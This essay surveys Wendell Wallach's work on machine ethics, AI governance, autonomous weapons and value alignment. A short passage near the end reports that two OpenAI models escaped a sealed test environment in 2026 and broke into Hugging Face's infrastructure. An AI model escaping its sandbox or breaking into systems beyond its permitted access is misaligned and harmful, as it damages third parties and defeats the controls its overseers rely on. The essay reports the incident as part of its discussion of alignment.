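# Wendell Wallach on moral machines and the agile governance of AI

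## Wallach's career, his levels of machine morality, and who answers for a machine's acts

Wendell Wallach (born 1946) is an American ethicist who writes about emerging technologies, especially artificial intelligence. He helped found machine ethics, the study of how to make computers and robots take moral considerations into account when they act. Later he turned to how societies can govern technologies that develop faster than the rules for them. In both areas, he starts from the premise that people are handing decisions to systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, and that somebody has to answer for what those systems do.

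### Career

Before working in ethics, Wallach founded two computer consulting companies, Farpoint Solutions and Omnia Consulting, which he turned over to partners and employees in 2001. He wanted to write, and soon accepted an invitation to join a new working group on technology and ethics at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. He recalled on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that Nick Bostrom and Bonnie Kaplan had started the group. Wallach became chair after Bostrom left and Kaplan had an accident. He led Yale's technology and ethics studies for eleven years, according to his Global Economic Summit speaker biography, *Wendell Wallach*.

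At a conference in Baden-Baden, Wallach met Colin Allen, a philosopher of science and mind, and Iva Smit, the consultant who had started the workshop there. (The podcast's transcript misspells Smit's name as "Eva Schmidt".) The three wrote several papers together. Wallach and Allen then wrote *Moral Machines*, published in November 2008 but dated 2009, and kept a blog of the same name. Wallach's *A Dangerous Master*, on governing new technologies, followed in 2015. He also edited an eight-volume library of essays on the ethics of emerging technologies, co-editing the machine ethics volume with Peter Asaro and the law and governance volume with Gary Marchant.

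From 2020 to 2024 he was a fellow of the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs. He and Anja Kaspersen jointly directed its Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative. Many biographies still list him as a current fellow, but the Council's profile page, *Wendell Wallach*, lists him as a former one. It also lists him as emeritus chair of technology and ethics studies at the Yale center, scholar with the Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics, fellow at the Institute for Ethics & Emerging Technology, and senior advisor to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute.

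### The argument of "Why Machine Ethics?"

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) make the clearest early case for the field in *Why Machine Ethics?*, a short article for engineers. They begin with the trolley problem, in which a driver must choose between killing five workers on one track and one worker on another. They point out that driverless trains already run in several cities, so a computer may one day face a similar choice, though their argument doesn't depend on such dramatic cases.

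Its first premise is that machines will act in situations their designers have not foreseen. Hundreds of people contribute to a modern system, and different companies build its components, so there may be no person or team that understands how the whole will respond to new inputs.

The second premise is that some of these situations carry moral weight. Allen gives a modest example. He drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card, then tried to buy fuel with it near the Pacific coast. The card company's computer registered a purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no purchases along the way, and flagged the account. A human agent cleared it over the phone. The three writers concede that a refused tank of fuel rarely matters much morally, but ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

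Allen and colleagues also assume that ordinary product safety does not cover such cases. Nobody blames a toaster for catching fire, though its designer may be at fault, and nobody can blame an autonomous system that does harm in ignorance. But the system's innocence does not protect the people it harms. They therefore conclude that a machine with enough freedom of action must be able to detect possible harm and choose among its options accordingly. They say it needs "ethical subroutines", a phrase borrowed from *Star Trek*.

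The three wanted only a system that behaves as if it were a moral agent. They called this an artificial moral agent, meaning a computer system built to factor moral considerations into its choices. They disagreed about whether a computer could have a mind, but thought the engineering could proceed either way. If such agents prove impossible to build or manage, they argued, people should rely less on autonomous systems and intervene more themselves. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, a 2009 article for general readers, Wallach argued more bluntly that people must either build moral decision-making into these systems or stop extending them to ever more activities, including weapons and service robots.

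The argument has a gap, because it assumes that designers cannot keep machines out of situations they have not foreseen. Wallach and Allen (2008) knew this, and on their blog they listed six strategies for preventing robots from harming people and estimated each one's chance of success. The first was to "keep them in stupid situations", where every consequence is predictable. They rated its chances extremely low, because engineers were already building systems they could not always predict and because consumers, industry and governments wanted more of them. That is a forecast about markets and politics, and most of the later dispute depends on whether it is right.

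### The case against building artificial moral agents

The fullest attack on these reasons is *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, in which van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that machine ethicists had never properly justified their project. The two philosophers wanted a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Their paper appeared online in 2018 and in a journal issue in 2019, so citations differ on the year.

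They answer the claim that moral machines are inevitable with a dilemma. A machine that works where lives are at stake either has a moral role or does not. If it does, somebody chose to give it that role and could have chosen otherwise. Their example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's speech and breathing whether someone is having a heart attack. The human operator still decides what to do. If the machine has no moral role, it no more needs ethics than a coffee machine in a hospital does.

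They argue that engineers have always prevented harm from dangerous machines by limiting their use or adding safety features, such as guards on lawn mowers and sensors on elevator doors, and that calling a safe robot "moral" invites people to believe it cares about them. They find the appeal to public trust inconsistent, since machine ethicists ask people to trust machines they also describe as unpredictable. They doubt that a robot could prevent people from misusing it, and ask whether a care robot should fetch an elderly person a fourth glass of wine. They say the claim that machines would reason better than people about morality presupposes a known standard of moral truth, and that handing moral decisions to machines might leave people worse at making them. They also argue that building such machines wouldn't teach us much about human morality, which depends on emotion, circumstance and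 evolutionary history as well as on theory.

The objection most relevant to Wallach concerns complexity. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote the "ethical subroutines" passage and answer that one can restrict the setting in which a machine operates. Nobody could predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, but this did not matter because it could only play Go.

Eight machine ethicists and commentators replied jointly in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). They agree that the research is worth doing, but they do not defend all the reasons, and several reject some. Susan and Michael Anderson recast the inevitability claim, arguing that companies are already developing autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically, so the need for machine ethics is inevitable even if moral machines are not. Ben Byford argues that in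 many fields, such as self-driving cars, a human in the loop cannot react in time. Fabio Fossa argues that if a task calls for moral agency when a person does it, automating the task hands over a moral role whether or not anyone meant to. Adam Poulsen would give robots moral latitude only within set limits and only where it helps, as in adapting care to a patient's values, and would not give it to a surgical robot. Alan Winfield defends the science but remains sceptical about putting such machines to use.

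Other philosophers have since objected to the moratorium and made a presumptive case for selling artificial moral agents. But some in the Aristotelian tradition think the critics of such agents were right, for deeper reasons than the ones they gave.

Oddly, the six reasons that Poulsen and colleagues set out to discuss do not include complexity, which was Wallach's main one. The critics reason better on this point, but Wallach's forecast has held up better. Restricting the setting does work, and a hospital or bank that can confine a system to a narrow task has little need of machine ethics. But developers now sell general-purpose AI agents because they can work in open settings. For those agents, the advice to restrict the context amounts to advice not to deploy them. That is a respectable position, but its supporters would have to win a political argument for it.

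### Two axes and three levels

How much ethics a machine needs depends on what it is and where it works. Wallach, Allen and Smit drew a chart to show this. One axis measures autonomy, how far a system acts without direct human control. The other measures sensitivity, which at its far end means sensitivity to ethical considerations. Any tool has a place on the chart, and curved boundaries divide the chart into levels.

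In operational morality, designers can work out more or less all the situations a system will meet and fix its responses in advance, so the machine's values are those of its engineers or their employer. Functional morality begins where designers can no longer do that and the system must assess moral considerations itself. A machine with full moral agency, the highest level, would be a moral agent in the same sense as a person. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview from about 2009, Allen warns against treating these as hard and fast distinctions. He also separates the lower two levels a little differently, by whether the decision lies with designers and programmers or with some capacity for moral reasoning built into the machine.

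A hammer has no autonomy or sensitivity, so it falls below all three levels, and the person swinging it is responsible for whatever is right or wrong about a blow. Wallach says a thermostat has a little of both, since it responds to temperature and switches the heating on or off unaided, but it doesn't respond to anything moral. If the manufacturer adds a minimum setting so that a frail tenant cannot freeze, a designer has foreseen a danger and fixed the response, which is operational morality in its simplest form.

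Suppose a company asks a present-day AI agent, a language model that can run software and work towards a goal for hours, to move its customer files to a new system overnight. The agent plans, writes code, reads the error messages and tries again, through hundreds of steps that no employee approves individually. Halfway through, it finds staff medical records in a folder due to go to an outside contractor. No engineer wrote a response for that situation, so by Wallach's criterion the agent is beyond operational morality.

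Allen's version of the definition is more useful for judging whether the agent has reached functional morality. An agent that stops and asks has identified an ethically relevant feature of the situation and acted on it, while one that copies the records without comment has not, even though both had the same freedom to act. On the chart, a system can gain a lot of autonomy without becoming more ethically sensitive, and Wallach and Allen feared this combination of high autonomy and low sensitivity. Functional morality in such an agent therefore depends on how reliably it notices ethically relevant features, which only testing can establish.

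The same agent usually has some operational morality too. Its developers may block certain commands, cap its spending or require a person's approval before it deletes anything. These fixed responses to foreseen dangers keep working when the agent's own judgment fails. Allen and colleagues note that philosophers and lawyers often take full moral agency to require a sentient being with free will, and competence at long tasks does not establish sentience or free will.

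In 2019, an interviewer from the Future of Life Institute asked Wallach for working examples of machine ethics, and he answered that there "really isn't much". The agent in this example, though unreliable, is a better candidate for functional morality than anything he could cite then.

### Who answers when nobody could have predicted the act

When a hammer causes harm, the user is to blame, or the maker if the head flies off. Blame is still fairly easy to trace when a machine has operational morality, because someone decided what it would do in that situation, and one can ask whether they decided well. Functional morality makes blame hard to assign. The engineers did not choose the harmful act and could not have predicted it, the user may have given a reasonable instruction, and the machine itself is not a fit object of blame. This creates a responsibility gap, in which a machine has caused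 harm and there is nobody one can fairly hold to account.

In 2006 Allen and colleagues raised but did not resolve the question of who should be responsible when an artificial moral agent does something harmful or illegal. They also asked whether development should wait for an answer. Allen later acknowledged the worry that the word "agent" helps people avoid responsibility for their technology. He hoped the phrase "artificial moral agent" would be jarring enough to make users cautious.

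Wallach holds that a human being or a company must always remain answerable for what a machine does. In *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021), a Carnegie Council podcast with Kaspersen, he applied this principle to financial markets, defence and every other walk of life. He argued that systems people do not understand or cannot control are unacceptable, and that society needs brakes that allow it to hold those who deploy a system accountable for whatever the system does.

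Wallach's principle closes the gap by attaching accountability to the decision to deploy a system, whether or not anyone foresaw the particular act. The company knew it was releasing a system whose behaviour it could not fully predict, which is a reply to the objection that it is unfair to blame it for something it could not have known. The Andersons, working within machine ethics, similarly want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on its designers and builders. The principle gives less guidance on how to divide responsibility when one firm trains a model, another builds an agent on it and a third deploys the agent.

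The principle is also in tension with his earlier work. In 2006 he and his co-authors expected that machines able to make moral decisions could be used in settings otherwise thought too risky. By 2021 he was ruling out systems that people cannot understand or control. The two positions are compatible if control means being able to limit and stop a machine without having to predict everything it does, except where a single unpredicted act is irreversible.

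### Autonomous weapons

The second strategy on the 2008 list was to keep dangerous weapons away from computers and robots. Wallach and Allen judged that it was "too late" for this, citing a semi-autonomous cannon of the South African army that had malfunctioned the year before, killing nine soldiers and wounding fourteen. They still thought there was time to restrict which weapons robots carry and where armies may use them.

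In 2016 Wallach testified on predictability to a meeting of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty through which states negotiate limits on particular arms. He argued that greater autonomy, intelligence and machine learning can make a system more accurate at particular tasks but less predictable overall. The risk then grows with the power of the munitions it carries, so a low error rate that may be tolerable with a rifle may be intolerable with a missile.

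Wallach objects to letting machines make life-and-death decisions because they are unpredictable, and he gives two further reasons. First, he told the Future of Life Institute that some decisions may require something like consciousness, so that whoever makes them can appreciate what they mean for the people affected. In his example on the 2021 podcast, a robot ordered to protect a soldier sees a surgeon bending over the soldier with a knife, and might not be able to tell treatment from attack. Second, no person can properly answer for a use of force that no person understood or controlled. Diplomats and campaigners call the remedy meaningful human control, which requires that a person understand and control a weapon's use of force well enough to be answerable for it. Wallach expects governments to argue that they must build autonomous weapons because their rivals will, but he does not think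 this makes relying on unpredictable systems any safer.

The best reply comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose 2009 book Allen described as the first to give a design specification for robots capable of lethal force. As van Wynsberghe and Robbins summarise his position, robots programmed with the laws of war and the rules of engagement would not rape or pillage as human soldiers have. The idea had military backing, since the US Army and Navy had both funded research on ethical behaviour in robots. Wallach accepted part of the premise in 2009, writing that machines need not share the desires, prejudices and fears that lead people astray, and so might be more moral than people.

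Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that there is no agreed moral standard to program. This objection is weaker for military robots than for other machines, because states have written down much of the law of war. Applying that law is the harder problem. A machine cannot follow a rule against attacking medical staff if it cannot recognise a surgeon, and nobody can tell from a design specification how often it would make that mistake. If robots did break the law much less often than soldiers in the field, Wallach's argument from understanding would be much weaker, and anyone who still opposed them would have to defend accepting more unlawful deaths.

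The argument from answerability would still hold. A robot cannot stand trial for a war crime as a soldier can, so a commander would have to answer in its place. That would be fair only if the commander understood the weapon well and had the power to stop it. Arkin's case for restraint does not require removing the person, since his safeguards could also check unlawful orders inside a weapon that a person controls.

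UN convention talks on autonomous weapons closed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a promise of further discussions to develop new rules within two years, according to the Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the conference's midpoint. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, and the final text leaves open whether any future rules will be binding. One diplomat from a country in favour of new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse". Three days before the talks closed, the International Committee of the Red Cross had warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

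## Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid ways to build moral judgment

If designers cannot foresee every situation, a machine needs some moral judgment of its own. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) discusses three ways to build it. A top-down approach starts from an ethical theory or a set of rules and builds the machine to follow it. A bottom-up approach lets moral behaviour emerge from learning, evolution or adjustment by feedback. A hybrid approach combines explicit principles with learned dispositions.

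The division between top-down and bottom-up approaches is older than Wallach's work on it. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, trace it to James Gips in 1991 and to an article that Allen wrote with two colleagues in 2000. Wallach, Allen and Smit worked out where each approach fails and argued that sophisticated machines may need both. A review of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews called the general framework excellent, and Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025) credit Wallach and Allen's work as among the first to formalise the field.

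In a hypothetical case, a home-care robot brings an elderly man his evening blood-pressure tablet. He pushes it away and says it makes him dizzy. The robot can wait, try to persuade him, call a nurse, or record the refusal and leave.

### Top-down: theories and rules

Top-down designers take an already specified ethical theory, work out what a computer would need in order to apply it, and write the algorithms accordingly. The theory might be utilitarianism, Kant's categorical imperative, the Ten Commandments or Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. This approach is appealing because people can read the standard and check the machine against it.

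Utilitarianism is hard to program, though it looks the easiest because it requires the machine to add up benefits and harms and choose the best total. Allen and colleagues point out that any action has essentially limitless consequences. If the man skips the tablet, his risk of a stroke may rise. If he takes it, he may fall on the way to the bathroom. If the robot presses him, he may stop trusting it and refuse tomorrow's tablets too, and his daughter may then have to give up work to look after him. The theory gives no point at which to stop adding, because a distant effect counts as much as a near one of the same size and likelihood. A programmer can impose a cut-off, but it will depend on the available computing power and may exclude the effect that mattered most.

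Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, has studied this difficulty formally. His *On the computational complexity of ethics* finds that most problems posed by ethical theories are hard to compute in every category he analysed. This supports Wallach and his co-authors, but it does not rule out approximation, which people rely on. Allen and colleagues noted that if nobody can compute what a theory requires, it is unclear how the theory guides human beings either.

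Rules avoid the endless calculation but conflict with each other. Under medical ethics, the robot should respect the man's choice and also protect his health. Asimov put preventing harm above obedience, so his robot would have to override the refusal, but forcing a tablet on someone is also a harm. Programmers can make some rules absolute and others flexible, but then they have to specify how much each flexible rule can give way. They also have to tell the machine what the words mean. "It makes me dizzy" could be a refusal or a report of a side effect that a nurse should hear about tonight.

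Top-down design can still be useful. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, allows that one theory can predominate within a narrow field, as cost-benefit reasoning can in finance. Problems arise when a system works in several fields at once.

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued in *A Challenge for Machine Ethics* (2009) that building a Kantian machine would itself violate Kantian ethics. For Kant, a moral agent must be free and must act from respect for the moral law. A machine programmed to obey the law isn't free in this sense, so it is not a Kantian agent. If engineers did build a Kantian agent, they would have created a rational being to serve their own purposes, which treats it merely as a means. Tonkens later brought a similar challenge against machines built to be virtuous.

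Allen and colleagues can reply to Tonkens that they only ever asked for a machine that behaves as if it were moral. A program that checks whether everyone could act on a given rule need not be a rational being, and nobody wrongs a program by using it. Another reply is to revise the Kantian account of autonomy so that an artificial agent could qualify. The first reply is better for present machines, but whoever relies on it can't also say that the machine has Kantian moral worth, and Tonkens's objection still applies to anyone who aims at full moral agency.

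### Bottom-up: learning and evolution

Bottom-up designers may use a theory to define the task, but they do not build the theory into the machine's workings. In the evolutionary version, many simple programs interact, those that score best on a measure of fitness reproduce with small changes, and cooperation may emerge over generations. In the learning version, an agent tries actions and its trainers reward the praiseworthy ones. Wallach hoped that theories of children's moral development, such as Jean Piaget's and Lawrence Kohlberg's, would suggest a curriculum.

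In the talk *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, Wallach (2007) described how the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a neural network on 22 cases. For example, Jack killing Jill was permissible if innocent lives were saved, but not if Jack made a lot of money. Guarini's results were mixed, and Wallach took them to mean that such a network would probably also need explicit principles, both to be accurate and to give any reason for its verdicts.

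Nurses might rate thousands of the home-care robot's attempts to deal with reluctant patients. The robot could then learn when to wait and when to ask again, which would be hard to write down as rules. But somebody has to choose what to reward. If the trainers reward getting patients to swallow their tablets, the robot may learn to nag patients, or to frighten them if that works better. Wallach admitted that it was unclear what the goal of an evolving moral agent ought to be.

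What the robot has learned is also hard to inspect, because it is spread across many numerical settings and no line of code specifies how the robot weighs a refusal against a risk. Inspectors can test its behaviour, but good results do not guarantee that it will behave well with a patient unlike any in training. Allen and colleagues compared training machines to raising children, which often fails to produce moral adults, and asked how reliable machine training would be. Wallach saw one advantage, that engineers could educate a single system and copy the result, although this would copy its faults too.

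### Hybrids and virtues

In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), Allen said that duties, consequences and dispositions all matter in a moral decision, "but none is paramount". People often react quickly, then reflect more slowly on what they did and adjust how they will react next time. A hybrid machine would similarly use learned responses in ordinary moments, and use stated principles to check and correct those responses.

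In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen draw on Aristotle for a model of the hybrid approach. They treat virtues as a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up because people can describe a virtue such as patience explicitly but acquire it only by practice. A patient robot would have a written standard of patience and a trained tendency to meet it.

In the illustration, the designers might forbid the robot to use force or to hide the tablet in food, and require it to report every missed dose and every new symptom to a nurse. Within those limits, training would shape how it speaks to the man and how long it waits. This is clearly better than a purely top-down or bottom-up design. But the learned part might classify the man as confused tonight, while the written principle requires the robot to respect his refusal. Wallach, Franklin and Allen, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision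 Making* (2010), say that a hybrid must specify how its two kinds of process interact. Working out that interaction is the hardest part of the design.

Others took up the virtue idea, mostly in theory. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, proposed that machines learn by imitating moral exemplars, as Aristotle thought people do. Stenseke found several such proposals but hardly any technical work that tried to implement them. His doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), offers his own framework. Groff and Symons (2023) question whether virtue theory can be applied to machines so easily. They argue that different moral theories presuppose agents with different capacities, and they compare machines with Aristotle's phronimos, the person of practical wisdom. A robot that copies what a wise nurse does does not thereby understand her reasons for doing it.

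### Supra-rational faculties

Even a well-designed hybrid could fail the old man if it couldn't tell whether he was frightened, confused or joking, or had thought it over carefully. Wallach and Allen therefore added what they call supra-rational faculties, capacities beyond reasoning that moral judgment may need. Their lists vary a little but include emotions, empathy, a theory of mind (recognizing that others have their own beliefs and wishes), social skill, consciousness, understanding what words mean, and having a body among other bodies.

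The argument is that reasoning works from a description of the situation, much of which these faculties supply. Wallach adds that people often settle what is acceptable as they go, by reading each other's reactions, so the robot may have no correct answer to look up beforehand. In a later Carnegie Council interview, he said that the book's subtext, an account of how human beings make moral decisions, may have mattered more than its explicit subject.

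He does not claim that every machine needs the whole list. A financial system can calculate net welfare without emotional intelligence, whereas a robot in a hospital or a home must recognise the feelings of the people around it. There is a strong case for machines that recognise fear, but a much weaker one for machines that feel it. In 2007 Wallach left open whether artificial moral agents would need emotions of their own.

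### LIDA: one cycle of a moral decision

Wallach and Allen worked with Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, to see how these parts might fit together. Franklin's team had developed LIDA, a model of human cognition based on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. In that theory, many specialised processes run in parallel and compete for attention, and the mind broadcasts the winner's content to the rest. In their 2010 paper, the three argue that ordinary cognitive processes of this kind can handle many moral decisions without a separate moral module.

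A cycle begins with perception. If LIDA ran the home-care robot, low-level detectors would pick up shapes and sounds, and perceptual memory would recognise a hand, a tablet and the word "dizzy". This memory also holds feelings, each with a positive or negative value, which represent what matters to the agent. The results enter a workspace, where they call up related memories, perhaps that the man fell last month. Small special-purpose programs called codelets then build a model of the present situation.

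In the next phase, attention, other codelets search that model for whatever they are built to find and form coalitions around it. One coalition might form around the missed dose and another around the risk of a fall. The strongest coalition's content is then broadcast throughout the system. In action selection, the broadcast activates stored templates, each consisting of a context, an action and an expected result. The system picks one action and carries it out. Franklin's team estimates that a cycle takes about 300 milliseconds in people, and that five to ten can occur each second because they overlap.

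Harder decisions take many cycles. Wallach and colleagues give the example of an employee tempted to copy the company's Photoshop software onto a home computer. One codelet proposes copying it, and a timer starts. The proposal brings to mind the rule against stealing, another codelet brings the objection to attention, and the timer stops. A supporting thought restarts it. If the timer runs out with no further objection, the agent acts on the proposal. Each restart allows a little less time, which keeps the agent from deliberating indefinitely. A rule that comes up often enough can become a habit, after which the temptation may not arise.

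The design is ingenious, and it shows concretely how a stated rule and a learned feeling could both shape one decision. One worry is that proposals and objections both weaken each time they come to attention, so an agent may act because an objection has faded, even though nothing has answered it. Strong links to feelings such as shame or fear are supposed to keep the important prohibitions strong. But the moral quality of the result then depends on those strengths, and the model does not specify what they should be. The paper concedes that LIDA in itself is morally neutral.

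Very little of this ran on a computer. Franklin's earlier program, IDA, did find new postings for US sailors at the end of a tour of duty. By 2010 his team had implemented parts of LIDA, but they had not yet designed the mechanism for learning what to attend to and had put language aside until the rest was finished. Nobody had built the codelets that would look for morally relevant information. The Photoshop dialogue describes how the model would work and does not report a test of it.

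### Does moral agency need consciousness?

In their 2011 paper, Wallach and colleagues argue that a machine without consciousness can make moral decisions in many situations by applying rules to the information it has. In complex settings, however, they argue that consciousness supports most if not all moral decisions, as it does decisions generally. They hold that a machine would have to be conscious to count as a full moral agent, and they also propose that a fully conscious agent must be able to make moral decisions.

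"Consciousness" here mostly means a function, the broadcasting of selected information throughout a system. LIDA broadcasts before it selects an action in every cycle, so consciousness serves its moral decisions almost by definition, and the model is not independent evidence that consciousness serves moral decision-making. As a separate reason, Wallach suggests that the two evolved together, because sustained attention helped animals in ambiguous situations where no instinct took over, as when a predator was in view but might already have eaten.

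The philosopher Steve Torrance holds that a moral agent needs empathy, that empathy requires sentience, and that only biological organisms can be sentient. Wallach and his co-authors take this view seriously. They write that if it is right, silicon machines will never get beyond "a kind of deductive empathy", working out that someone is in pain without any sense of what pain is like. But they deny that every moral challenge calls for more. Deductive empathy would probably be enough for the man and his tablet, though it would be a poor substitute if he wanted company while he was dying.

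### From value alignment to embodied virtue

By 2020 Wallach was less confident that formal methods would be enough. In *Moral machines* (2020), he and Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology now at Edinburgh, criticise value alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people value. They observe that this work relies on notions such as utility functions, preferences and optimisation because they suit computers. None of these has ethical significance in itself. A utility function can rank cruel outcomes as easily as kind ones, and a preference may be vicious. They conclude that people can be sure of human-level machines only if those machines embody something like virtue or moral character. Wallach had already written in 2007 that advanced systems would need a character they could not and would not dismantle.

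Wallach and Vallor are right that the formal method of alignment does not determine what is good. A defender of alignment can answer that a utility function may have any content, so engineers could give it good content, but they would still have to work out what is good by other means. In a later conversation for the Carnegie Council (2022), Wallach said that he and Vallor also considered existing ethical philosophy inadequate for AI, so neither expected philosophers simply to supply the missing content.

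The premise about embodiment is shakier, partly because the word has two meanings. It can mean having a virtue as a settled disposition, or having a body in a world with others, which Wallach has long counted among the supra-rational faculties. Cruz (2019) makes the strongest claim for bodies in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that fully general intelligence requires one and that embodied machines would come to share the foundations of human morality, including sociality and the acknowledgement of shared resources.

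Language models are evidence against the first half of that claim, since they have no bodies and now do skilled work in many fields. History gives little reason to take comfort in the second half, because people with bodies and strong social ties have organised a good deal of cruelty. A narrower claim still holds, that a machine acting among people must perceive them well and respond in time, and it probably needs practice in real homes and hospitals to learn how. This supports giving machines sensors and supervised experience, but it doesn't show that they need bodies that can be injured.

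### Language models as hybrids

The way developers now give language models their values resembles the hybrid approach that Wallach and Allen described. A model first learns from text, which is bottom-up learning on a scale that researchers in machine ethics had not planned for. Developers then write down how they want it to behave and train it towards that description. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 generally favours good judgment over strict rules, but includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. The company uses the text to produce training examples and to rank answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes training models to recall the relevant safety rules and reason about them before answering.

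So these systems are hybrids, and Anthropic's resembles the virtue version, with a written ideal of character and a trained disposition. Early machine ethicists expected written principles to sit in the control architecture and screen the machine's choices, whereas a constitution works mainly by shaping training, and the trained model then interprets it. This eases the old problem of meaning, because a language model can work out that "it makes me dizzy" may report a side effect. But it also gives up much of the guarantee that made top-down design attractive, because developers can't deduce from the constitution what the model will do.

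Allen and two colleagues proposed testing machines with a moral Turing test, in which a judge reads descriptions of what a person and a machine did and tries to identify the machine. They used actions so that conversational skill would not decide the result, and they warned that matching human conduct might be too low a standard. Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*, ran a version with written moral evaluations. A representative sample of 299 American adults, not knowing the source, rated GPT-4's evaluations above those written by people on almost every measure, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. When asked to identify the machine's evaluations, they did better than chance, possibly because GPT-4's were better. The experiment is a good measure of how moral a model sounds, but its use of written evaluations instead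 of actions allowed verbal skill to affect the result, which Allen had wanted to avoid.

Consistency is a harder test for language models. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gave several models 22 dilemmas and compared their answers with those of 285 Americans. When a moral rule conflicted with a better overall outcome, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. A second study with 474 people found that most of the models, but not the people, also leaned towards answering "no", so the models' advice flipped when the researchers reworded the question. The researchers compared models before and after their final training and traced both biases to the stage that turns a raw model into a chatbot, where developers also instil much of its character.

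Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But a home-care robot with the same fault could answer "no" both when asked whether to call the nurse tonight and when asked whether to wait until morning.

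## Value alignment, superintelligence and existential risk

Wallach worked mostly on machines with modest abilities, such as a care robot that might face everyday moral problems. Other researchers started with the prospect of a machine far more intelligent than any person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), coined the term "friendly AI" for the problem of keeping such a superintelligence safe, and that work led into value alignment. In the Future of Life Institute's *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (2019), an interview with Lucas Perry, Wallach called the two lines of work "very different projects" but thought they were starting to converge.

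### Can a machine learn its way to ethics?

Machine ethicists expected capabilities to grow gradually, whereas friendly AI researchers assumed that very high intelligence would arrive. Wallach thought the projects would converge because a machine has to understand what preferences and norms are, and how they apply in different contexts, before it can work out what humanity wants. The first alignment experiments used the limited systems of the time, so Wallach regarded them as machine ethics experiments under another name. He complained that researchers with grand aims kept running into problems with low-level implementation.

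Perry countered with a hypothetical system that aims to help people and is very good at learning preferences. It could study every book and film, watch how people behave, talk with them, and generalise from individuals to the species. Ethical theories are part of what people care about, so the system would learn them too, and nobody would need to build them in. Wallach objected only to the starting assumption that such a system was available. He said that to get one, engineers would first have to go through the stages that machine ethicists had described.

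Perry has turned out to be closer to the truth about the route. Developers trained language models to predict text, and the models gained a working grasp of preferences, norms and contexts from that training, not in the separate stages Wallach expected. He had allowed for this, saying he had no idea how much unforeseen AI tools would help.

Perry's conclusion doesn't follow, though, because his imaginary system also "wanted to help us", and learning what people want does not make a system want to help them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed environment during an internal cybersecurity test, as Riemer and Peter (2026) recount in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. The models reached the open internet and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did this even though the human writing used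 to train such models contains many objections to break-ins.

Wallach and Vallor's objection that preferences can be vicious applies here too, since somebody would have to decide which preferences to correct. Wallach said in Carnegie Council's *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity, with Wendell Wallach* (2024) that the fashion for value alignment had pushed philosophers aside for a while, until alignment researchers began practical projects and found they needed ethics again. So he was right that the two fields would meet in work on present-day systems, though those systems developed in a way he had not expected.

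### Puerto Rico, three workshops and Asilomar

Wallach met the alignment community at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held it without journalists so that people could speak freely (its page *AI conference*, 2015). Wallach later recalled 89 participants, of whom three or four worked actively on ethics. He and James Moor, a philosopher of computing at Dartmouth, were the only two from machine ethics, and he described them as backbenchers. He found that most of those who talked about value alignment had little or no idea that machine ethics existed.

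Elon Musk pledged $10 million for safety research at the meeting. That summer the institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, according to its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015). It recommended $180,000 for Wallach's project, which its grant page lists as *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines*.

The Hastings Center used the grant to run three two-day workshops of 20 to 25 people each. Wallach chaired them with the computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Bart Selman of Cornell, and Gary Marchant joined as a fourth chair to cover governance. The group's draft final report, *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics* (Wallach, Gomes and colleagues), dates the series from fall 2015, but Wallach's conference slides, *Silo-Busting* (2017), put the first workshop in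 April 2016 and the second, on value alignment and moral machines, that fall. For the third, planned for April 2018, he proposed practical near-term problems whose solutions might help control advanced AI later.

Participants set aside autonomous weapons and technological unemployment because other groups were already working on them. They discussed whether near-term safety work provides a basis for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at nearly all cognitive work, or whether AGI poses fundamentally different problems.

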